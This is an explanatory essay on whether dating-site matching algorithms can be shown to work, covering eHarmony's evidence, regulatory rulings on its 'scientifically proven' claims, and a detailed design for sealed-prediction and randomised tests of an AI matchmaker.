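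In simplified form, the two estimates are

$$\text{individual} = b_0 + \sum_k b_k F_k, \qquad \text{couple} = d_0 + \sum_k d_k \Delta_k,$$

where $F_k$ is a person's score on factor $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the two people's scores. The patent doesn't give a working set of the weights $b_k$ and $d_k$, so nobody could use it to calculate Ruth's matches. The inventors also describe a version that uses a neural network.

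The individual estimate resembles an actor effect, because it describes how satisfied Ruth tends to be with anyone. Only the couple estimate concerns compatibility. Matching people with similar individual estimates means customers who are easy to be happy with meet one another, and so do customers who aren't. This may please the first group, but it doesn't raise average satisfaction.

A patent isn't evidence that an invention works better than the alternatives. An examiner has to consider whether a dating algorithm is new, useful and not obvious, but doesn't have to check whether the couples it matches are happier.

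#### Similarity and happiness

The company could cite the study by its own employees, Carter and Buckwalter, as evidence that similar couples are happier. They compared husbands' and wives' answers to 124 questions and calculated how closely the answers agreed. Agreement averaged 0.76 among eHarmony couples and 0.58 among the others. Across all the couples, it correlated 0.63 with marriage quality, which would explain about 40% of the variance. In the national samples from Australia, Britain and Germany, similarity explained less than an additional 0.5%.

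The difference probably comes from how Carter and Buckwalter measured similarity. Their questions asked people how happy, caring, depressed and isolated they were. If Ruth answers 7, 6, 1 and 2, and Carl, a stranger, answers 6, 7, 2 and 1, their answers correlate at 0.92 because both are content. The spouses were already married when they answered in 2007, and happily married people also tend to agree on such questions, so a good marriage can produce the similarity that is supposed to explain it. The researchers who used the national samples subtracted the typical answers before measuring similarity, but Carter and Buckwalter don't report doing so.

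Gonzaga later described stronger evidence at a conference of psychologists. Tierney reports that eHarmony had followed more than 400 couples it had matched, and that their questionnaire scores correlated with their satisfaction four years later. The couples had filled out the questionnaires before they met, so their marriages couldn't have influenced the answers. According to Tierney, the newest algorithm matched people on six things: agreeableness, the wish for closeness, passion, extroversion and openness, spirituality, and optimism.

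Harry Reis, one of Finkel's co-authors, replied that an agreeable person "would, in fact, get along famously with anyone in this room". If agreeable people are happier whomever they marry, questionnaires will predict satisfaction without any matching. eHarmony could have tested this on its own records by checking whether the couple score predicted satisfaction after accounting for each partner's individual score. The study was unpublished when Gonzaga presented it, so his audience couldn't see whether the company had done this. Of the six, spirituality seems the most likely to matter for compatibility, because stated ideals made the most difference for religion in the worldwide study.

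### The case against matching strangers

Finkel and colleagues asked whether even the best possible algorithm could use what two strangers say about themselves to predict how their relationship would turn out. They concluded, without trying to guess eHarmony's formula, that such an algorithm could account for only a very small share of the differences between couples. Their argument has several premises, some stronger than others.

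**A dating site lacks most of the relevant information.** Researchers usually explain a couple's success by the partners' own qualities, the way they treat each other, and their circumstances. A site that matches strangers has no record of how they treat each other, because they haven't met. Nobody can know in advance whether a factory will close or a child will fall ill, and the sites that Finkel and colleagues reviewed didn't ask about some known risks, such as an unstable job.

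This limits how accurate a forecast can be, but it doesn't show that the limit is low. How two people argue depends partly on what they were like before they met, so a questionnaire could help predict how they will argue. Companies could also add questions about money and health.

People's own qualities predict little about their relationships. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, is the personality trait with the largest effect, and it generally explains less than 5% of the differences in satisfaction over time. Having divorced parents roughly doubles the risk of relationship difficulties, but many people with divorced parents do well. Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to the companies. In the 43 pooled studies, all of a person's traits together explained up to 12% of the differences in later satisfaction.

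Dating sites can predict that some people would be poor partners for anyone, and turn them away. In Scientific American's *The Scientific Flaws of Online Dating Sites*, Finkel and Susan Sprecher call this a worthwhile service for the people a site accepts. But it doesn't predict whether two particular people are compatible, which is what companies advertise when they promise someone uniquely suited to you.

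Research on similarity doesn't supply the missing evidence. Couples of the same race or ethnicity had a 31% risk of divorce within ten years, compared with 41% for mixed couples. But most people already marry within their own group, and matching white Catholic graduates with each other still leaves each of them thousands of candidates. Similarity can also do harm, because marriages in which both partners are depressed do worse than the separate effects of each partner's depression would suggest. Agreement about religion and who should do the housework is more promising, since couples have to make those decisions together.

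In a study of more than 1,000 Chinese couples, however, shared values accounted for 27% of the differences in wives' satisfaction and 28% in husbands'. Finkel and colleagues reasonably treat this result as an outlier because no other study had found an effect that large, but the study would be worth repeating.

PerfectMatch and Chemistry.com paired some customers for their differences, such as a flexible person with an inflexible one. Decades of research have found no good evidence that couples with opposite personalities are happier. In one experiment, pairs of women working together did better if one took the lead, but they adopted these roles after they met, so an algorithm couldn't have used them to make the match.

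Either selection or belief in the algorithm could explain the happy couples that the companies cite as evidence. Finkel and colleagues searched for randomised experiments on dating sites or their matching procedures and found none.

Together these premises make a strong case against the questionnaire sites of 2012. They don't rule out that compatibility depends on many combinations of traits, each with a small effect. They also apply less directly to a company that records people's voices or learns from ratings after dates. Finkel and colleagues themselves suggested learning from such ratings, comparing it to how Netflix learns from film ratings.

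Finkel and colleagues also ask for more disclosure than a test of accuracy requires. They argue that outsiders can't evaluate an algorithm meaningfully unless the company reveals which traits it uses and how it weights them. Outsiders do need those details to learn why the algorithm works or whether another laboratory could rebuild it. But someone can find out whether a cola tastes better than its rival without knowing the recipe, and the experiment that Finkel and colleagues propose would work even if the algorithm stayed secret. So the companies' need for secrecy explains why they don't publish their formulas, but not why they don't publish a fair comparison.

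### What regulators did

American law already required evidence for such claims when Finkel and colleagues wrote. They quote guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, under which an advertiser who writes "tests show X" must have at least that level of support. Customer testimonials don't count as scientific evidence, and a company that uses one must support the claim it conveys. Finkel and colleagues knew of no case in which federal or state agencies had examined dating sites' claims in this way. Dating companies had challenged each other's advertisements, and the advertising industry's self-regulatory body upheld the objections in several cases.

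The most detailed official ruling came from Britain, where eHarmony advertised its matching system as "scientifically proven" on a London Underground billboard in July 2017. According to Global Dating Insights' *eHarmony Returns with Updated ‘Scientific’ Ad Following UK Controversy*, Lord Lipsey, joint chairman of a parliamentary group on statistics and a former council member of the Advertising Standards Authority, complained about the ad.

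eHarmony told the authority that the advertisement promised only a scientific approach and not guaranteed love. It said that it had built the algorithm from data on more than 50,000 married couples in 23 countries. As evidence it supplied its patent and two studies, which were the American marriage survey it had funded and Carter and Buckwalter's comparison.

The authority rejected both studies. In the survey, eHarmony couples had the highest average satisfaction, but the result wasn't statistically significant. They had broken up less often than couples from other dating sites but more often than couples who had met by email, in online communities or through blogs. eHarmony had used the same survey in the United States, and Legally Sociable's *Both eHarmony.com and Match.com claim to be #1 sites for marriages* quotes eHarmony's advertising as claiming the lowest rate of divorce and separation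 of *all* online and offline meeting places. The authority rejected the staff study because its couples had selected themselves.

Most usefully, the authority pointed out that neither study showed what share of all eHarmony's users had found lasting love, a figure customers need when deciding whether to join.

In 2018 the authority ruled that the advertisement was misleading and told eHarmony not to repeat the claim without adequate evidence. The Irish Times' *Success of online dating is not ‘scientifically proven’* (2018) reports that the company's UK managing director said he respectfully disagreed. It also reports that the authority had ruled against eHarmony in 2009, over a television advertisement that said 2% of American newlyweds had met through the site. The company had extrapolated the figure from an online survey but presented it as definitive. After the 2018 ruling, eHarmony released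 a reworded "scientific" advertisement.

More recently the FTC has applied its rule to AI. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such comparisons without evidence. In 2025 the agency accused Workado of advertising that its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy, when an independent test had found 53% on general text, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

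The case against DoNotPay is the closer parallel for dating companies, because "as good as a lawyer" and "better than a matchmaker" both compare a machine with a person. Under the FTC's approach, a company must run the comparison before making such a claim.

Regulators still can't settle whether an algorithm works. They consider whether the company had evidence for a particular advertising claim, usually after someone has complained, and the company can respond by rewording it. A promise to understand users really well gives regulators little to investigate. Price claims are easier to check. ASA's *Dating services* describes a 2018 case in which the authority upheld a complaint about a dating site's advertised savings after finding that nobody had ever paid the supposed full price.

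### Testing an algorithm without its code

To find out whether an algorithm predicts well, someone has to run it on new people and see what happens, even if the code is public. An outsider needs the predictions, proof that the company made them before the outcomes were known, and outcomes that the company didn't select. There are several ways to get these, each with weaknesses.

#### Sealed predictions

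The company can score pairs of people before they meet and give the file to an outsider, who opens it once the outcomes are known. If the company doesn't want to hand over the scores, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing one score would change the hash, so the company can't edit its predictions after the dates without detection.

Sealing prevents leakage and stops a company from fitting its formula after the results are known, a practice that made John Gottman's divorce predictions hard to judge. But the company could still seal many files and open only the best. If 20 worthless algorithms each have a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The company should therefore register a single file. The outsider should choose the pairs, because the company could otherwise include only those whose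 results are easy to predict, such as any pair with a very popular man.

#### Randomised trials inside the service

Unlike sealed predictions, a trial can show whether matching causes better outcomes. Finkel and colleagues proposed comparing customers who get the real algorithm with three other groups. The first would wait to join, to show what happens without the site. The second would hear the same claims but meet people at random, to measure the effect of believing in the algorithm. The third would get only the part of the algorithm that identifies good partners in general. If customers who get the real algorithm do better than the third group, compatibility is the likely reason.

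A company has to agree to a trial on its app and may limit what outsiders can say about it. One group of academics tested new matching algorithms with a dating company but couldn't name the company because they had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so customers can't tell which app the results apply to.

The groups can also interfere with each other. Suppose the algorithm does nothing except send the ten most popular men in a city to the women in its group. Those women will have better dates than the women in the random group, who no longer meet those men. If the company gave the algorithm to everyone, the advantage would disappear, because there would still be only ten of those men.

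#### Test accounts

Outsiders can do some audits of a matchmaking site without permission, such as creating two accounts that differ in one answer and comparing whom the site recommends. If a company says it matches people on 29 dimensions, but changing the answers on most of them never changes the matches, the claim is doubtful.

OkCupid is unusually easy to check because its formula is public. The formula includes a margin of error, so two people with three questions in common can't score above about 67%. An auditor who saw a 90% score for two such test accounts would know it was false. People running test accounts during OkCupid's experiment could have noticed such errors.

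A test account has no preferences, so it can't show whether anyone likes the person the site recommends. It may also break the site's terms, and real users may spend time writing to somebody who doesn't exist.

#### Data access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once a national regulator has vetted them. The research has to concern systemic risks, such as harm to minors or elections, and a platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose its trade secrets. When this access began in October 2025, the EU's list of these platforms included video, shopping and social media sites but no dating apps. The law may therefore help researchers test a video site's claims about its recommendations, but it is less likely to help them test a dating company's claims.

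European data protection law also entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. In 2017 the journalist Judith Duportail used this right and received about 800 pages from Tinder. Volunteers could pool such files to study whom an app showed them and whom they liked. But the files mostly record behaviour inside the app, so volunteers would have to add how their dates went. People who request their data may also not be typical users.

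#### Silent updates

Any of these tests applies only to the version of the algorithm the company was running at the time. eHarmony's evidence for its 2017 billboard came from couples who had reported their engagements or marriages between 2003 and 2007 and from people who had married between 2005 and 2012. Shambora reports that in about two years the company went from analysing a few dozen variables per user to hundreds, including how long people took to answer an email about a match. By 2017 it had also cut its questionnaire from about 450 questions to 150. Even a flawless study of the earlier couples would therefore have provided little evidence about the system eHarmony was advertising in 2017.

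The problem is worse for a matchmaker that relies on another company's language model, because the supplier may change the model, and the matches could then change without anyone at the dating company deciding to change them. An auditor can detect changes by asking the service to score the same 1,000 invented pairs every month and checking whether the scores shift. A shift doesn't show whether the predictions got better, so someone would have to repeat the test with real people. A company could instead freeze a copy for testing, but its customers might then be using a different version.

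#### Assessors inside the company

Some AI developers have begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors at both companies examine safety, not how well the models predict what people like.

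A dating company could give an assessor access on similar terms. Without revealing the formula, the assessor could confirm that the sealed scores came from the version customers use, keep a record of updates, and count the customers who never found anyone. If the agreed scope covered the code but not the customers who left, the assessor could describe how the algorithm works and still not know whether it does what the advertisement says.

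## A test that could decide such a claim

Suppose a company sells an AI matchmaker that interviews customers by voice, and advertises that it is better than you or your friends at predicting whom you will like. The company could settle whether this is true in about a year and a half with 1,040 single people, a friend of each, and 5,200 short dates. The dates would have to be new. Shang and colleagues tested their simulated dates on existing speed-dating and divorce data, which is an inexpensive way to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing. But anyone can download the speed-dating data, so a recent language model may have trained on the answers.

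### The claim and the sealed predictions

The company begins by rewriting its slogan as a sentence that could turn out to be false:

> Among single people aged 25 to 45 who join the study, the matchmaker's score, calculated before two people meet, correlates more strongly with how much one especially likes the other after a 20-minute date than either that person's own forecast or a friend's forecast does.

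"Especially likes" refers to the relationship effect.

The company has to choose the measure now, because a later choice could decide the result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be nearly 100% accurate, because few posts get that many. When the task is instead to predict the number of re-posts, the model explains about 35% of the variance.

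The company then freezes a copy of the matchmaker, including its instructions, its settings and the exact version of any language model it rents. It scores every possible pair, gives the file of scores to an outsider and publishes the file's hash. This keeps ratings made after a date out of the inputs. The best simple baseline that Ye and colleagues listed for the Columbia data used such ratings as inputs.

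### The rivals

Ten days before the dates, Ruth looks at a profile, a photo and a minute of recorded speech for each of ten men. She forecasts how much she will like each one, on the scale she will use after meeting him. A friend she has chosen also forecasts her ratings from the same material. The matchmaker and the friend have information of their own as well, so the test can show only whose forecasts to rely on, not why they are better.

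Ben's popularity score is the average forecast of the nine other women who will meet him. The last baseline is a regression that uses the age gap, religion, the distance between two people's homes and whether each wants children. An outsider should build it from the same past dates that the matchmaker learned from, because Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own model than into tuning the baselines.

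### The dates

A computer draws groups of ten men and ten women at random within narrow age bands, since customers can already filter by age. Everyone meets all ten people of the other sex over two evenings. People who date their own sex can all meet each other, with only small changes to the analysis. The random draw produces pairs that the matchmaker would never have introduced, which avoids restriction of range.

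Daters, friends and hosts never see a score, because the false match percentages OkCupid showed users changed how they behaved. Penn State's *Tailoring affects people's perceptions of dates suggested by online dating apps* reports that users judge how date-worthy someone is partly by how the app says it picked them. The organisers therefore tell everyone, truthfully, that a computer drew the groups at random.

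After each date, both people rate the three statements about liking that the Northwestern students rated. They rate them again two days later, before the organisers pass on contact details between people who both said yes. Two months later the organisers ask everyone whom they have met again, and after a year they ask who is in a relationship with whom and how happy they are. They also ask the people who found nobody, because eHarmony's study of its own couples left those customers out. This is close to the study that Joel and colleagues called for in 2017.

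### The analysis

The analyst receives the predictions in columns marked with letters, without knowing which column is the matchmaker's, and fits

$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + p_j + \beta S_{ij} + \gamma F_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is Ruth's liking for Ben, $S_{ij}$ is the matchmaker's score for the pair, $F_{ij}$ is one rival's forecast, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual. The terms $a_i$ and $p_j$ account for Ruth's generosity and Ben's popularity, so $\beta$ measures what the score adds to the rival's forecast about this particular pair. The analyst fits the equation three times, with Ruth's own forecast, her friend's and the regression's as the rival in turn. *The Social-Relations Model for Asymmetric-Block-Design Data*, a tutorial, shows how to estimate the three effects in R, including for yes-or-no outcomes such as contact.

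This equation can't test the popularity score, because $p_j$ already accounts for it. So the analyst also fits a version without $p_j$. That version covers everything that makes Ruth prefer one man to another, including his popularity. A matchmaker that has learned only who is popular will do well in that version but no better than chance in the main one.

Suppose that in the main analysis the matchmaker's score correlates 0.15 with compatibility, Ruth's forecasts correlate 0.10, and the two sets of predictions correlate 0.5 with each other. Ruth's forecasts alone explain 1% of the variance in compatibility, and the two sets together explain 2.3%.

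The analyst then divides each correlation by the noise ceiling. If the relationship effects on the evening correlate 0.64 with those two days later, the best possible correlation with one evening's ratings is √0.64, or 0.8. The matchmaker's 0.15 becomes 0.19 and Ruth's 0.10 becomes 0.125. Estimating the ceiling from the three statements within one evening would give a higher figure, about 0.92 at Northwestern, because a passing mood affects all three answers alike. Dividing can't change who wins, since the ceiling is the same for every predictor.

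### How many dates

For independent pairs, the number needed to detect a correlation of $r$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation, which statisticians call 80% power. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 780 pairs, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 3,140.

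These pairs aren't independent, because each person goes on ten dates. If the matchmaker overrates Ben, it does so on all ten of his dates for the same reason, so the analyst learns less from those ten errors than from errors about ten different men. The main analysis avoids this by removing each person's average. But estimating the averages uses up 19 of a group's 100 dates, leaving the equivalent of 81 independent ones.

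The version that keeps popularity in has a smaller effective sample. If popularity accounts for a share $s$ of the differences in the scores and a share $t$ of the differences in liking, and everyone has $m$ dates, this version needs about $1 + (m-1)st$ times as many dates as it would if the dates were independent. With ten dates each, $s$ at a half and $t$ at a quarter, the factor is 2.1, so 5,200 dates give about as much information as 2,450 independent ones.

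The company claims to beat its rivals, not just to do better than chance. To detect a lead of $d$ over a rival whose predictions correlate $q$ with the matchmaker's, the study needs roughly

$$n \approx 2(1-q)\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{d}\right)^2$$

independent pairs. With $q$ at 0.5 and a lead of 0.05, that is again about 3,140. The matchmaker also has to beat both Ruth and her friend, and two tests with 80% power each may leave only a 60% chance of passing both. Raising the power of each to 90% guarantees at least 80% for the pair, and takes a third more dates.

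| What the study has to detect | Independent pairs | Dates, in groups of ten by ten |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation of 0.10 | 780 | 1,000 |
| A correlation of 0.05 | 3,140 | 3,900 |
| A lead of 0.05 over one rival | 3,140 | 3,900 |
| A lead of 0.05 over both rivals | 4,200 | 5,200 |

The last row gives the size of this study, which depends on a guess about $q$. Cole, Abitante and colleagues advise researchers to repeat such calculations with the highest and lowest plausible values of the quantities they assume. The study needs 2,100 dates if $q$ is 0.8 and 10,400 if $q$ is 0. But the company can measure $q$ before anyone goes on a date, because $q$ depends only on the predictions.

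The outcome after a year will be much less informative. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) reports that both people wanted another date in 686 of 4,011 usable pairs in the Columbia data. At that rate, 5,200 dates would produce about 890 such pairs. If one in ten of them is still together a year later, the study will have about 90 couples, and the matchmaker's score would need an AUC of about 0.58 to be distinguishable from chance. A smaller effect on lasting relationships could easily go undetected.

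### A separate trial of benefit

The dates can't show whether the matchmaker helps anybody, because its scores don't affect who is introduced to whom. To find out, the company needs a trial in which introductions depend on the scores.

A trial of refugee placement, a different kind of matching, is a good model for such a test. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 2,000 refugee cases, each a person or a family, placed with the Swiss migration authority. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm recommended the canton where it predicted the best employment overall. For the rest, the system drew a canton at random. The two halves had identical but separate quotas, so no case took a place from a case in the other half, and neither the officials nor the refugees knew where a recommendation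 came from. Over three years, adults in the randomly placed half were employed for 22.3% of the months, and adults in the algorithm's half for 2.2 percentage points more. The 95% interval for that difference only just excludes zero (0.05 to 4.33 points), and the researchers had agreed the sample size with the authority instead of calculating it from the statistical power they needed.

A dating company can copy the separate quotas by splitting its men and its women at random into two pools. The matchmaker arranges the introductions in one pool, and a computer draws them at random in the other. Everyone gets four introductions, so the matchmaker can't improve its average by sending the popular men to more women. The message and the kind of venue are the same in both pools. The matchmaker has to choose from half the customers, as the Swiss algorithm did, so the trial may understate its value.

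Suppose that after a year, 10% of the people in the random pool are in a relationship with someone they met through the service. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 680 independent people in each pool. Because both members of a couple succeed together, their outcomes aren't independent. This doubles the number needed, so the trial needs about 2,800 customers across both pools.

An experiment can also compare regions instead of splitting the pool. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) describes an experiment on the Japanese dating service CoupLink, which gave a new algorithm to one region and kept the old one in another. According to its registry entry, the experiment covered just two regions, ran for two weeks, and included the number of dates among its main outcomes. CoupLink counts a mutual like as a date. Using two regions keeps the groups apart, but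 makes it hard to separate the algorithm's effect from other differences between the regions during those two weeks.

Wang (2026), in *Experimental Design for Matching*, keeps everyone in one pool. Suppose the matchmaker would pair Ruth with Ben and Nina with Adam, while the random plan pairs Ruth with Adam and Nina with Ben. Choosing any pair from one plan rules out both pairs from the other. Wang proves that such conflicts always form separate chains and loops. An experimenter can therefore work along each one, deciding at random whether to include the next pair if the previous choice still allows it. On a long chain, the best probability for this decision approaches 41%, below 50% because including one pair blocks the next. Choosing between the two whole plans with a single coin toss would also be unbiased, but adding customers wouldn't make the estimate more precise.

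### What each result would allow the company to say

With 5,200 dates, the measured lead over a rival has a margin of error of about 0.03. A lead above 0.03 therefore supports the claim. A lead below 0.02 rules out a true lead as large as 0.05, and the company should promise beforehand to withdraw the slogan if that happens. A lead between 0.02 and 0.03 doesn't settle the matter, and the company shouldn't use the slogan yet.

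| Result | What the company could claim |
|---|---|
| The score doesn't predict liking | Nothing about prediction |
| It predicts liking, but no better than the popularity score | It can tell who is generally popular |
| It predicts compatibility, but adds nothing to the regression | It judges who suits whom about as well as a simple formula |
| It adds to the dater's own forecast without beating it | Its score is worth considering alongside your own judgement |
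| It beats the dater but not the friend | It predicts whom you will especially like on a first date better than you can from a profile |
| It beats both | It does so better than you or your friend can from a profile |
| It beats both, and also at predicting who is together after a year | The same for relationships |
| Customers do better in the benefit trial | Its introductions lead to more relationships than random ones |

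The claim in the last row can be true whatever the results in the other rows, because Ruth's friend may be the better judge of any one man and still be unable to search through 1,400 people. Even a clear win would be small. With correlations of 0.15 and 0.10, the winner would pick the better of two equally popular men 55 times in 100, and the loser 53 times.

### Shopping and medical choices

The same study costs less with shampoo. The company posts each person eight unmarked bottles, chosen at random so that people don't try only what they expect to like, and asks for a rating of each. Two of the bottles hold the same shampoo, so differences between their ratings help estimate the noise ceiling, the limit that inconsistent ratings place on any prediction's accuracy. The company compares the algorithm's predictions with the shopper's own forecast, a partner's forecast and the bestseller list.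 A few months later, it checks which shampoos people buy with their own money.

The benefit trial is simple too, as long as the shop doesn't run out of stock. The trial is harder for holiday flats, where one customer's booking removes the flat from everyone else's choices. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) models this kind of market and compares experiments that randomise the customers with experiments that randomise the listings.

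In medicine, researchers cannot randomly assign patients to treatments they may not want, but they can start by running the model in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions about real cases and nobody acts on them. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies* describes this stage as a necessary first step. A trial of the model's benefit would then use patients who can still speak for themselves. Each patient would give sealed answers, and a coin toss would decide whether a relative sees the model's prediction before guessing those answers. Detecting an increase in the relatives' accuracy from 68% to 73% would take about 1,300 independent decisions in each group. Researchers should count wrongly predicted refusals and wrongly predicted acceptances separately, because a patient may fear one far more than the other.

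### Published guidance

Hofman and colleagues' preregistration template has two parts. Researchers complete the first before they train a model, listing the outcome, test data, measures and baselines, and the second before they test it, describing the finished model and stating whether they have already looked at the test data. The plan above follows the same order, with the advantage that its test data won't exist until the dates take place.

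The template's creators tried it on six doctoral students who work on machine learning. Several had to be reminded to commit to a single approach. Half said they would keep to the plan even if the test result disappointed them, but the other half described fixes that involved going back to the test data. A sealed file and an outsider who holds the outcomes make it impossible to go back.

Other guidance covers what researchers should report afterwards. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) contains 32 questions for any science that relies on machine learning, agreed by consensus among 19 researchers. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for medical prediction models. A dating company could use nearly all of these items, including those on when researchers measure the outcome, why they chose the sample size, how they handle missing data (here,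 people who don't turn up) and what role the funder played. The item on publishing the full model lets researchers state that it is proprietary, so a company can complete the report without disclosing its algorithm.

TRIPOD+AI has no item on comparison with human predictors, which a claim to beat people needs. Collins and colleagues also stress that their checklist is for reporting and doesn't measure quality, so a company could satisfy every item by fully describing a badly designed study. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* attributes the spread of leakage partly to reporting standards that don't deal with it properly.

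GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural research that uses language models, has 14 core items. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces its instructions, under which researchers who use several models for different purposes should complete the relevant sections for each model. That would apply to a matchmaker with one model for interviews and another for scoring. Such guidance helps only if researchers use it, and *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 216 studies of medical text summaries in which 211 mentioned no reporting standard.

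### Cost, ethics and changing models

At $150 per dater, $30 per friend and $1,000 per evening for a venue, the dates would cost the company about $290,000 before staff. That is a little over twice what eHarmony paid to collect its survey of American marriages, which couldn't be used to answer this question. The company can also limit its losses by registering a rule to stop after 13 of the 52 groups if the matchmaker is then behind the daters' own forecasts. The trial would stop there half the time if the matchmaker had no real lead, and about 5% of the time if it had a true lead of 0.05.

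The benefit trial should cost less, because the company arranges introductions anyway. The Swiss researchers estimated that their algorithm cost 50 francs per adult to run, since officials had to place the refugees with or without it.

The study is needed because nobody knows yet that the matches are good, which also answers the objection that random introductions waste people's evenings or withhold good matches from them. But daters have to agree to take part, and OkCupid went wrong by not getting their agreement. The organisers should explain the lottery and the hidden scores before anyone signs up, let people rule out partners they would never accept, and get everyone's permission to show their profile to other daters' friends. A university ethics board waived consent for the Swiss trial because the placements were routine and the data came from official records. A dating company can ask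 its customers, so it has no such reason to skip consent. After the last survey, it can show people their scores.

The hardest objection is that the company will have replaced its matchmaker before the year is up. A model may also change while keeping the same name. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns that suppliers may make such changes, and lists the identifiers and access dates of the models it used.

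The company could test a procedure for updating the matchmaker instead of a single version. In the Swiss trial, the researchers retrained the algorithm on new data about every three months but kept its inputs, type of model and goal fixed, so their result applies to the whole procedure. The trial also showed that a fixed procedure's benefit can change as conditions do. The algorithm had learned from pre-pandemic data, and it made no detectable difference for refugees who arrived in 2020 and 2021. For those who arrived in 2022 and 2023, the gain was 3.9 points.

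The outsider could also keep the interviews, profiles and outcomes from the 5,200 dates and let the company score new versions on them without releasing the outcomes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) favours this kind of repetition, with independent teams running the same evaluation on later versions and on other companies' models. The outsider would have to publish how many versions the company had tried, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. After enough attempts, the company would need data from new dates.
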